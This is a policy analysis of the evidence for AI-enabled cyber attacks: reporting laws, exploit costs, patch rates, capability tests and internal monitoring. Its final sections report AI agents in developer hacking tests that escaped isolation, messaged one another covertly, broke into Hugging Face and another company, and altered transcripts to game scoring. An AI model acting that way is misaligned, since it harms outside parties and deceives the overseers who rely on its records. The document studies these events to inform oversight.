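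California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI models, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law's narrow definition covers theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model if either kills or injures someone, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. A risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Hacking meets that definition only if the model also acts without meaningful human oversight.

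Two cases from 2026 show what could fall outside SB 53. In late October hackers stole about $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, far above the law's financial threshold. But if people were directing the AI tools used in the theft, it would probably not count as a catastrophic risk under the law. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI reported in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a cyber security test. No attacker was involved and nobody was hurt, so the incident could qualify only under the clause on deceiving the developer, if at all. It fits the EU code better, as a possible serious cyber security breach.

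New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours and is due to take effect in January 2027.

Some organisations that suffer attacks must also report them. The EU's NIS2 directive requires operators of important services to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, send a fuller notification within 72 hours, and normally send a final report within a month of that notification. Under rules that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2023, a listed company must disclose a cyber security incident within four business days of deciding that investors would consider it important.

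| Rule | Who reports | First deadline | Does the public see the reports? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developers of the most capable models | 2 to 15 days under the code | No general duty to publish them |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier AI developers | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Only anonymised totals, once a year |
| NIS2 | Operators of important services | 24 hours | Not normally |
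| SEC rules | Listed companies | 4 business days | Yes |

The SEC's filings are the only individual reports in the table that the public can routinely read, and SEC rules don't require a company to say whether the attacker used AI. NIS2 doesn't specifically require this either. The developers' reporting duties do concern AI, but they apply only to severe cases that the developer discovers. If a criminal uses a model to break into a medium-sized company and steal its customer records, the victim may have to report the theft, but probably nobody has to report the AI's part in it. Regulators could narrow this gap at little expense by asking on existing breach forms whether investigators found signs of AI use and what those signs were.

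AI companies privately share some information about threats through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. This could help them recognise an attacker who spreads an operation over several companies' models, but it doesn't give outsiders a count of incidents.

California's SB 53 exempts individual incident reports from the state's public-records law, but from 1 January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary, with public totals, for the governor and legislature. Because only severe incidents qualify, the first summary may contain very few cases or none, even if there have been thousands of smaller AI-assisted break-ins.

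## How widely the tools are used and how exposed the targets are

Incident reports come after an attack, but officials can often measure adoption and exposure sooner. "Adoption" can mean three things. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), an expert consultation for US decision-makers, covers AI as a tool for attack, a tool for defence and a target. Any of the three can grow without the others. A hospital that installs an AI assistant gives criminals a new system to attack, even if neither the criminals nor the hospital's security team use AI in their own work.

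Each meaning needs its own indicator. For attackers, Miessler's index, which is separate from the incident tracker, lists attack tools and the real attacks in which investigators have found them. For defenders, Anthropic's dashboard (2026) shows how many flaws the company's models have found in open-source software and how many of those the maintainers have fixed. For AI as a target, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counts the flaws that attackers have exploited in AI products. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws.

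| Meaning of "adoption" | Indicator | Source | Updated | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers use AI | Open-source attack tools seen in real attacks | Miessler | As new reports appear | Misses private tools and unnoticed attacks |
| Defenders use AI | AI-found flaws with a released fix | Anthropic | About monthly since August | Covers one company's reports to open-source projects |
| Organisations use AI that others can attack | Exploited flaws in AI products | Garrity | Every six months | Counts flaws, not the systems that contain them |

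### What attackers can buy or download

The price of an attack can fall before anyone carries one out, which makes it a useful early warning. The price that matters is for a finished job, including the failures along the way:

cost per working exploit = cost per attempt ÷ share of attempts that succeed.

GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos Preview (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). At GLM-5.3's success rate of about 12%, an attacker paying $5 per attempt would spend about $41 per working exploit.

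Le Fil IA (2026), a French site that publishes machine-written news summaries, reports that GLM-5.3 Flash, a lighter version of the model, built a reliable attack on the Chrome browser for $20.40 at Zhipu's rates. If that covers only the run that worked, the full cost was higher. The figure also covers only one task on one target, and the exploit is worth little if most people have already updated their browsers.

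Anyone can download GLM-5.3, and its safeguards are weak. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past these safeguards 64–100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu. However, the US Commerce Department's testing centre also ranked GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model in its own assessment.

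Officials could track how long an open-weight model takes to match a restricted one. Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April, and Zhipu had released GLM-5.3's weights by early September, so the delay was no more than about five months, which is roughly how long defenders had to prepare.

Although GLM-5.3 is openly available, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out on 6 October, more than a month after its release, that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but a month is a short time. Anthropic took two months to disclose the spying campaign that used Claude Code, even though it had logs of the attackers' activity, and nobody has such logs when GLM-5.3 runs on private machines.

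Attackers also need a scaffold, and many are free. Miessler's index lists 154 open-source scaffolds. Investigators have found 14 of them in real attacks by 26 groups, and have tied seven to confirmed breaches. These are minimum figures, because attackers may have used some of the other 140 without leaving recognisable traces, and gangs can build their own. But some groups must have used the same scaffold, so defenders who learn to detect a popular one may catch several attackers.

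Downloads are easier to count, but they don't measure criminal use. Resecurity's *When AI Becomes the Attacker* notes that developers originally made tools such as PentestGPT and Strix for authorised security testing. Students, researchers and companies' own testers may therefore account for most downloads, and an automated system can download a tool again every time it rebuilds a program. A gang, on the other hand, can attack many firms with a single download.

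Counts of exploits posted online have similar problems. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that VulnCheck's researchers had reviewed more than 17,800 public exploits and write-ups by mid-August, already 87% of their total for all of 2025. Their most common reason for rejecting a project on the code-sharing site GitHub was that it contained no exploit code. AI-written fakes are also common for flaws that have been in the news.

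### From discovery to repair

Finding a flaw does not improve security by itself. Someone has to check it and report it to the maintainers, who have to write and release a fix. Everyone who runs the software then has to install the fix, preferably before an attacker exploits the flaw.

Anthropic's dashboard covers the steps up to the release of a fix. It is part of the company's Project Glasswing, which also gives selected defenders access to Mythos. The dashboard omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft find and quietly fix in their own products.

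| Stage | Findings by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fix released | 629 |

The stages don't track a single group of flaws. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without an outside check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. The first row is also much less reliable than the others because it counts candidates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as distinct crashes or suspected flaws that nobody has yet checked. Fewer than 2% of candidates have a fix, mostly because people have had time to examine so few of them.

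Critics use a lower figure for fixes, which comes from Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Garrity's analysis of the ledger found 217 findings marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. That is a repair rate of about 4%, compared with 12% on the dashboard. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German IT site, attributes the difference to what each figure counts. The dashboard's 629 fixes include every fix that maintainers have released, even if they never replied to the report, while the 217 are only the findings with the status "fixed" in the ledger.

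Both rates make repair look slower than it is, because many of the reports are only weeks old. The 1,611 entries in the ledger when Anthropic launched it in May allow a fairer comparison. Maintainers had fixed at most 39% of them by November, assuming all 629 fixes were for flaws on that first list. Some of the rest may have turned out to be duplicates or mistakes, but five months is long enough to suggest that repair is slow.

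Part of the problem is the quality of the reports. The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, a rate that includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't plan to fix. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had assessed 25 of 34 Anthropic reports and found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were minor. The two results are consistent if the curl reports were among those that skipped the outside check. Unchecked reports can create a lot of work for volunteers.

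KIberblick's publisher runs a much smaller AI search and checks every finding before reporting it. Maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it has reported. The publisher has an interest in that comparison, and the sample is only 15 projects, but the result supports the idea that progress is limited more by people's time to check findings than by the models' ability to find flaws.

A released fix protects only those who install it, and Anthropic warns that its count of fixes doesn't show how widely people have installed them. Tenable (2026), summarising Verizon's annual breach report, puts the median time to patch at 43 days, up from 32. In 31% of the breaches Verizon studied, attackers got in by exploiting a flaw, making this the most common method.

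### Why a steady share means more exploited flaws

By 13 November VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries for 2026 in the CVE catalogue, a public list that gives each known software flaw a number. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) also gives a count of 97,664 from another tracker, which recorded 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to people searching code with AI. Some of it has other causes. For example, Zero Day Clock, a public site that tracks exploitation, points out that the CVE programme has allowed more organisations to add entries.

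Attackers have exploited about 1.4% of this year's total, or 1,363 flaws. The share has stayed steady, which sounds reassuring until one multiplies it by the total:

exploited flaws = recorded flaws × share exploited.

If the share of recorded flaws that are exploited stayed at 1.4%, there would be about 670 exploited flaws among 48,150 and about 1,400 among 100,222. A security team would have to deal with the larger number even though the share hadn't changed.

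The real increase over 2025 was probably smaller than in this example, because the share used to be higher. It was 1.9% in the first half of 2025, according to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026), and 2.7% in late 2023. But the number of exploited flaws seems to have grown quickly this autumn. VulnCheck counted 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, or about 80 a month. If its later count of 1,363 used the same method, the average since July has been about 190 a month.

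Other lists also show growth, but less of it. Additions to the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) catalogue of exploited flaws rose 37% in a year, while recorded flaws rose 105% (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). Google's researchers had counted 141 exploited flaws by the end of August, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google*). At that pace, the full-year total would be about 210, up roughly two-thirds.

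CISA's catalogue leaves out a lot. On 8 November, VulnCheck published a batch of flaws in OpenEMR, a free medical-records program that serves an estimated 100,000 healthcare providers. It also put deliberately vulnerable copies of the program online to see who would attack them. The first attacks came within a day, and more than 1,000 followed over the next 23 days, from 12 internet addresses. CISA's catalogue still had no OpenEMR flaws in early December, according to *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026).

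VulnCheck's 1.4% is the number of flaws newly exploited in a period divided by the number newly published in it. Some of the exploited flaws are years old, so the ratio is not the chance that attackers will exploit a given new flaw. It can also fall just because more organisations file entries. Zero Day Clock shows the two counts side by side and deliberately does not divide one by the other, which is safer.

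Flaws that AI discovers don't seem especially attractive to attackers. Garrity counted 1,061 flaws from the first half of 2026 credited to AI-assisted discovery, of which attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%. In November, the figure for flaws credited to Anthropic was two out of 442. The flaws may not have been very useful to attackers, or defenders may have fixed them in time, which would be a success for AI-assisted defence.

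### How much time defenders have

The median time from a flaw's publication to its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Such a drop can happen without attackers becoming faster. When the number of new flaws grows quickly, a larger share of known flaws is new, so the ones attackers choose tend to be newer too. The number exploited within 31 days of publication hardly changed, at about 200 in the first half of 2026 and 194 in 2025.

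Although the 80-day median is longer than the 43 days a typical organisation takes to patch, roughly 200 flaws were exploited within 31 days, before such an organisation would have been protected. That number is equal to about 40% of all flaws newly exploited in the half-year. For 23% of the newly exploited flaws, attacks started on or before the day of publication, so even instant patching would have come too late for some victims.

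Other firms report even less time between disclosure and exploitation. Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation starts within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). Rapid7 and VulnCheck presumably track different sets of flaws, so policymakers shouldn't treat the difference between one firm's figure for last year and the other's for this year as a trend.

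### When the AI is the target

Attackers exploited 28 flaws in AI products in the first half of 2026, about 6% of Garrity's total. Intruders who attacked Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, looked for login details, probably including those for OpenAI's and Anthropic's services. An organisation's AI tools can therefore give attackers access to AI services that the organisation pays for.

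The number of recorded flaws in a product is a poor guide to how dangerous it is, because a high count can come from thorough reporting as well as from bad code. gregkh, a Linux developer, posted a list of the vendors with the most recorded flaws in the first half of 2026. OpenClaw, an AI agent, had 495, more than Oracle or Apple, and gregkh praised it for taking responsibility. An official would learn more from how many installations outsiders can reach and what each one has permission to do.

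The theft from Binance in October 2026 shows why permissions matter. Hackers took about $6.3 billion, and the FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Futurism reported in November that Binance's investigation had found months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of one of the company's own AI tools. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argues that the hijacking was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

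If Segal is right, testing the attackers' models would have given little warning, because the attackers may not have needed a capable model. The risk from a company's AI tool depends largely on which accounts and data it can reach and who can give it instructions. A hijacked tool that only reads public prices would do little harm, but one that can change payment systems could cost billions. None of the indicators in the first table counts tools with that kind of access.

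### Can defenders contain what they can't repair?

Many security professionals think established controls can limit most of the damage. Matt Hartman, a former CISA official, wants AI companies to monitor their agents, restrict their permissions and watch for unusual behaviour. Ciaran Martin, who used to run the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, rejects a warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a swarm of AI agents could take over the whole internet within 6–12 months. Martin objects that Amodei didn't explain how the swarm would survive or avoid the police. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) collects these and similar views.

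Defenders can also reduce the work by setting better priorities. Microsoft's October release covered 1,415 flaws, and attackers were known to have exploited just one. In June CISA told federal agencies to set repair deadlines by asking four questions: whether outsiders can reach the system, whether attackers already exploit the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control the flaw gives them. In the worst case, an agency has three days to make the repair. This is a sensible way to use limited staff, but asking whether attackers already exploit a flaw can't help the first organizations they attack.

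Others think repair is too slow for this to be enough. The National Academies expect AI to favour attackers in the near term, because it can speed up their work more easily than it can speed up patching, which takes coordination and care to avoid breaking things. Google's researchers found that hackers are getting better at using AI to work out from a patch how to attack the flaw it fixes. A new patch can therefore increase the risk to anyone who hasn't installed it.

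For similar reasons, Anthropic will normally give maintainers 30 days instead of 90 before it publishes a serious flaw, starting in January 2027 (*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026). The company argues that other people's models increasingly find the same flaws, so it can no longer expect a flaw to stay secret for three months. It accepts that critical infrastructure may need longer and that the change could put more pressure on maintainers. A shorter deadline helps if maintainers have been putting off fixes they could make, but if they are already working as fast as they can, it gives attackers a description of the flaw sooner.

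The two sides are partly discussing different dangers. Martin's argument is about AI taking over the internet, while the worry about slow repair is mostly about ordinary break-ins, which could become much more common without such a takeover. Controls that limit what an intruder can reach also make slow repair less dangerous. If an intruder gets into a clinic's unpatched records server but can't reach the backups or other machines, the clinic may lose data but can keep treating patients. Such controls are usually in place at large banks but often missing at small clinics.

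We can't tell how well containment works from counts of flaws and fixes. A better test would be to check a fixed sample of internet-facing organisations every month and record how many still run software with a known exploited flaw and, after each break-in, whether the intruder got beyond the first machine. If patching stayed slow but fewer intruders got beyond the first machine, that would be good evidence that containment was working.

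## Which policy decisions each kind of evidence can support

Monthly checks on patching and containment would help an official decide where to spend money on defence, but they would be little help in deciding this week whether a company should publish a model's weights. At that point nobody outside the company has used the model, so test results may be the only direct evidence about it.

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues for testing AI agents on messy real tasks and gives a general reason to test early. New abilities take time to spread, so a test can show what agents may soon do at scale while institutions still have time to adapt.

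An incident database can't give the frequency of a disaster that has never happened. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, from October 2026, instead works out how such an attack might happen and which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute. It ends with nine predictions that later events could prove wrong. A capability test can't give the probability of such an attack either, but it can show that one of the obstacles to it has gone.

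Tests are also hard to replace when a decision is irreversible. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that publishing a model's weights can't be undone. Anyone who waited for incident records would get them too late to inform that decision.

### Did the scores rise first?

Test scores rose before AI-run attacks appeared, as they should have if tests give early warning. AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks leading models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, got a similar figure of 5.7 months for the period since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. In *AI Hacking Incidents*, all the cases in which AI did attack work date from March 2025 or later, and in every earlier case AI only assisted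 a person.

The fact that test scores rose before attacks appeared is weak evidence that the tests predict attacks. A model must be able to run an attack before it does so, so scores on any relevant test would almost certainly have risen first. A fair check would also count false alarms. One possible false alarm is the surge in phishing that was expected after ChatGPT's release but didn't happen.

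What people knew at the time also matters. In November 2025, AISI estimated that task length was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, after AI-run attacks had begun, it put the doubling time at 4.7 months. Task length grows about 2.8 times a year at the November rate and 5.9 times at the February rate, so an official who planned around the earlier estimate would have expected less than half the growth.

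In October 2025 Anthropic publicly warned that AI had reached an "inflection point" in cyber security, based on evaluations that showed abilities doubling in six months. When Anthropic disclosed the Claude Code spying campaign a month later, CFR, a US foreign-policy think tank, cited the warning and wrote that attackers had still moved faster than expected. But Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) dates the first detection to mid-September, so the attack had already started when the warning came out, although the public hadn't yet heard of it. OpenAI's results that summer had been less alarming, since GPT-5 couldn't complete any of its cyber-range scenarios unaided.

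Tests have a better record on previously unknown software flaws, where a public test demonstrated the relevant skill well before the first known criminal use. Systems in the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government contest that ended in August 2025, found 18 such flaws in real software. Nine months later, Google caught criminals with an exploit they had apparently developed with AI for an unknown flaw. According to the OECD monitor, they had planned to use it on a large scale against an open-source administration tool.

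The record supports the claim that a test can show a kind of attack has become feasible some months before investigators catch anyone attempting it. Two or three episodes are too few to estimate the usual lead time, and they don't show how many attacks will follow a given rise in scores.

### What it costs to wait

Waiting for records has a price that depends on how fast misuse is growing:

misuse when the report arrives ÷ misuse when it happened = 2^(reporting delay ÷ doubling time).

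Suppose misuse doubles every six months and reports reach officials nine months late. Nine months is 1.5 doubling periods, so misuse is about 2.8 times as high by the time an official reads about it. If the report describes 100 cases a month, there are now about 280 a month.

| Reporting delay | Misuse doubles every 6 months | Misuse doubles every 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.3 times larger | 1.1 times larger |
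| 9 months | 2.8 times larger | 1.7 times larger |
| 15 months | 5.7 times larger | 2.4 times larger |

The delays in the table are realistic. Guru and colleagues published their study of banned accounts on 3 June 2026, when its newest data were about two months old and its oldest about 15 months. The growth rates are much less certain. Cases in the incident tracker in which AI did attack work have doubled roughly every four months, but some of that growth comes from investigators looking harder. Misuse can also jump when a new tool appears or fall when police arrest a gang, and the formula would be wrong in both cases.

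A small trial with no reported harm also doesn't rule out many incidents after wider adoption. Suppose 300 companies each try a new AI agent for a month and none has a serious incident. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of 300 trials without an incident is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so 1% is the 95% upper bound on the rate. A shortcut called the rule of three puts this bound at 3 ÷ *n* after *n* trials without an event. If 20,000 companies then adopted the agent, a rate of just under 1% would mean nearly 200 serious incidents a month.

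The rule comes from medicine, where a drug trial may finish without a suspected side effect appearing. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of such a result to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. The same question matters for the 300 companies, because if they would have noticed only half of their incidents, the bound doubles from 1% to 2%. *Missing data as data* makes a similar point about burglary surveys. A report of no burglaries is much stronger evidence if 99% of residents answered than if 10% did.

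Real deployments break the other assumptions too. The 300 trials have to be independent, but companies often buy the same product from the same supplier. If ten suppliers set up all 300 agents, and each supplier's customers are safe or unsafe together, there are only ten independent trials. The shortcut doesn't work for so few, but the full calculation gives a bound of about 26%. The companies also have to resemble later users, and those that volunteer may have better security than a small clinic. The rate won't stay constant either, because attackers have more reason to study a product once thousands of companies use it.

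The bound is also easy to mistake for an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule can overstate the frequency of a side effect that nobody has seen. A trial of 300 companies that finds no harm doesn't suggest that 1% of users will be harmed. That result is a reasonable basis for a somewhat larger trial, but a poor basis for an irreversible step.

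### Matching the evidence to five decisions

Several published proposals help match evidence to policy decisions. CSIS, a Washington think tank, recommends that tests measure how much closer a model brings a particular kind of attacker to a specified harm. Its *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* also recommends that agencies buying leading AI systems require repeated tests, incident reports, audit logs and a new assessment after any material change in performance. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes research linking capabilities to outcomes, so that governments can tie policy triggers to specific results.

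The table applies these ideas to five decisions. The pairings and triggers are an analysis built on the proposals and have no official standing.

| Decision | Test result that matters | Observable that matters | What should trigger a review | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General release of a closed model | What each kind of attacker can do with and without it | Misuse per active account | The model completes an attack it had failed in tests | The developer |
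| Restricted access | Its lead over models that anyone can use | Stolen accounts, and fixes that users have installed | An unrestricted model catches up, or a criminal gets in | The developer and approved customers |
| Strength of safeguards | How often skilled testers get past them | Misuse that filters missed, and honest users they blocked | A bypass that works on many kinds of request | The developer |
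| Publishing the weights | Ability after hostile retraining | Exposed targets, and attacks with existing open models | New evidence before publication; afterwards, only the next model | The developer before, nobody fully after |
| Funding for defence | The trend across all leading models | Unpatched systems and how far intruders get | Scores speed up, or exposure stops falling | Security agencies, scanning firms and insurers |

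A company can stop future use of a closed model after releasing it, so the evidence for release doesn't have to be conclusive if someone will act quickly on bad news. How much access outside testers need depends on the result. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access. At the lowest, testers can only send requests and read the answers, with minimal information about the model. At the highest, they can examine its inner workings and get comprehensive information about it.

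The lowest level of access is enough to prove that a model can carry out an attack, but supporting a claim that it can't takes much more access and time. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. One way to define it would be to tie the level of access to the claim that a developer wants to make.

Restricting access to a model is worth the drawbacks only while the model is well ahead of what anyone can get elsewhere. In mid-2026, AISI found that the leading open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. A restriction therefore gives defenders a few months, and the fixes they install in that time are the best sign that they are using it. Reviewers should also check which defenders have been left out. OpenAI brought the model-sharing platform Hugging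 Face into its trusted-access programme only after OpenAI's own models had broken into the platform (OpenAI, 2026).

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) compares automated tests, expert red teams and uplift trials as tests of safeguards, and finds that each rests on different assumptions about who is misusing the model. For example, a trial with novices could show that filters stop casual criminals, but it would reveal little about whether they stop a patient expert. After release, the most useful measurement is the amount of misuse in a random sample of conversations that the filters let through, which companies rarely publish.

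Publishing weights calls for the strictest test, because users can retrain the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists "malicious fine-tuning", in which testers retrain a model for harm, among its priorities for cyber misuse. Knowing what comparable models already cost to run would also help. Publishing a model adds less danger if attackers can already download an equally capable one, but it could still matter if the new model is much cheaper to run. At advertised prices, a long cyber-range run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the less capable DeepSeek V4-Pro.

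Withdrawing a tool or model after publication does little to limit its spread. GitHub removed an AI hacking framework called ARTEX, but researchers later identified 8,427 of its control consoles on the internet by their addresses. Of these, 7,596 first appeared after the removal, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026). One user can run several consoles, so this isn't a count of users. ARTEX is a framework, not a model, but copies of a model's weights are just as hard to recall.

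Funding for defence can rest on the weakest evidence of the five, because better backups and faster patching are useful even if the predicted attacks never come. Defences also take the longest to put in place. Four to seven months is enough to install an urgent fix but rarely enough to replace a hospital's old computers. In *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus*, Hodgson, Horton and Malone (2025) advise governments to prepare for AI-enabled attacks before they know the precise capabilities or timing. They recommend continued war games, more AI expertise in government and more resilient critical infrastructure.

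An official who waits for the attack figures to agree might wait for years. A privacy organisation counted about 10% fewer US data breaches in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. *Timeline of major 2026 cyberattacks as threats surge* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that the number of organisations named on ransomware gangs' leak sites rose by about 40% over the first nine months. Both figures could be right, since they count different things.

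### Harm before release

All five decisions concern what happens outside the company that built the model. In July 2026, serious harm occurred before any of these decisions. OpenAI was running a difficult hacking test on several models with reduced safeguards. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from one another, but they got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face and parts of OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never intended to release.

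No release decision would have covered that model, and the voluntary US framework, which focuses on nearly finished models, would probably have missed it too. In another such case in July, Claude Opus 4.7 reportedly got into the systems of a real company during one of Anthropic's cyber tests, according to the AI Incident Database. The company's web address matched that of a fictional target.

A higher test score would not have helped much either, because OpenAI was running the test to find out how capable the models were. Observing internal use could have helped. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents leaving messages for one another and getting on to the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alarm about similar behaviour on 27 June, but that staff on call decided the evaluation didn't need to stop.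 The agents' activity caused an outage in early July. OpenAI rebuilt the affected system and resumed testing, and within days the agents had found another way to communicate.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI had the agents' complete records but didn't connect the agents to the intrusion until 20 July. It already had software that checked models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but wasn't running it on these tests. OpenAI calculates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be optimistic, since OpenAI had improved the software with the incident in mind.

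The breach also shows why a model can behave differently in a test than it does for customers. When OpenAI later reran the hacking test with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell, in some cases by a factor of 100 or more. The safeguards that protect the public can therefore be missing where a company keeps its most capable models.

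Internal use needs its own triggers. OpenAI now requires monitoring of the reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they have tools in training or evaluation. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. This clear rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. Regulators could ask other developers for similar rules and a record of how often staff overrode an alert.

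Outsiders can currently see how an AI company uses its own models internally only if the company lets them. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. They took no payment, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from what they published, and their remit did not include its response to the earlier warnings. The Decoder reports that METR, where two of them work, has since called for independent investigations of the root causes of such incidents, and accepts that these could take weeks or months.

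### When the numbers become targets

The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test would score them. They wrongly believed that an automated judge would check whether they had solved each task in the intended way, so many looked for ways to fake the record of their actions. Wijk and colleagues examined transcripts and found that agents had altered small parts of about 7% of them. A regulator who relied on those transcripts to decide whether a score was genuine could have been misled.

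A hacking score also gives companies two opposite incentives. A high score helps sell a security product, so a developer may train its model on the benchmark. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, told Axios that this could be happening if every model scores 95%. But if a high score brings government review and a delayed launch, the developer has a reason to put less effort into elicitation or to submit an early version that falls just below the threshold. An official who sees a low score then can't easily tell whether it reflects caution or weak testing.

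Usage figures are just as easy to distort. If misuse fell by a quarter while a developer doubled the share it caught, reported cases would still rise by half. A regulator who treated that increase as a failure would punish the developer for better detection, and other developers would learn to look less closely. Developers could most easily meet a target for more bans by closing the accounts of clumsy beginners and honest security testers.

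Reporting rules can raise or lower the number of incidents reported. A cyber security adviser quoted by Stevenson says that disclosure rules, insurance requirements and better detection all reveal more incidents, so a rise after a new law may reflect the law rather than more incidents. But a deadline that starts when a company "reasonably suspects" its model was involved gives the company some reason not to investigate. Patching deadlines can also backfire if managers meet them by recording a repair before anyone has checked that it works.

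Officials can reduce these effects by keeping some tests private and changing them regularly, and by paying outside testers from public funds so that the testers don't depend on a developer's goodwill. They can pair each count with a measure that is harder to manipulate, such as an auditor's random sample of accounts that the company did not flag. They should penalize companies that conceal incidents or ignore alerts, and ensure that a company that promptly reports a problem is better off than one that never looked for it.
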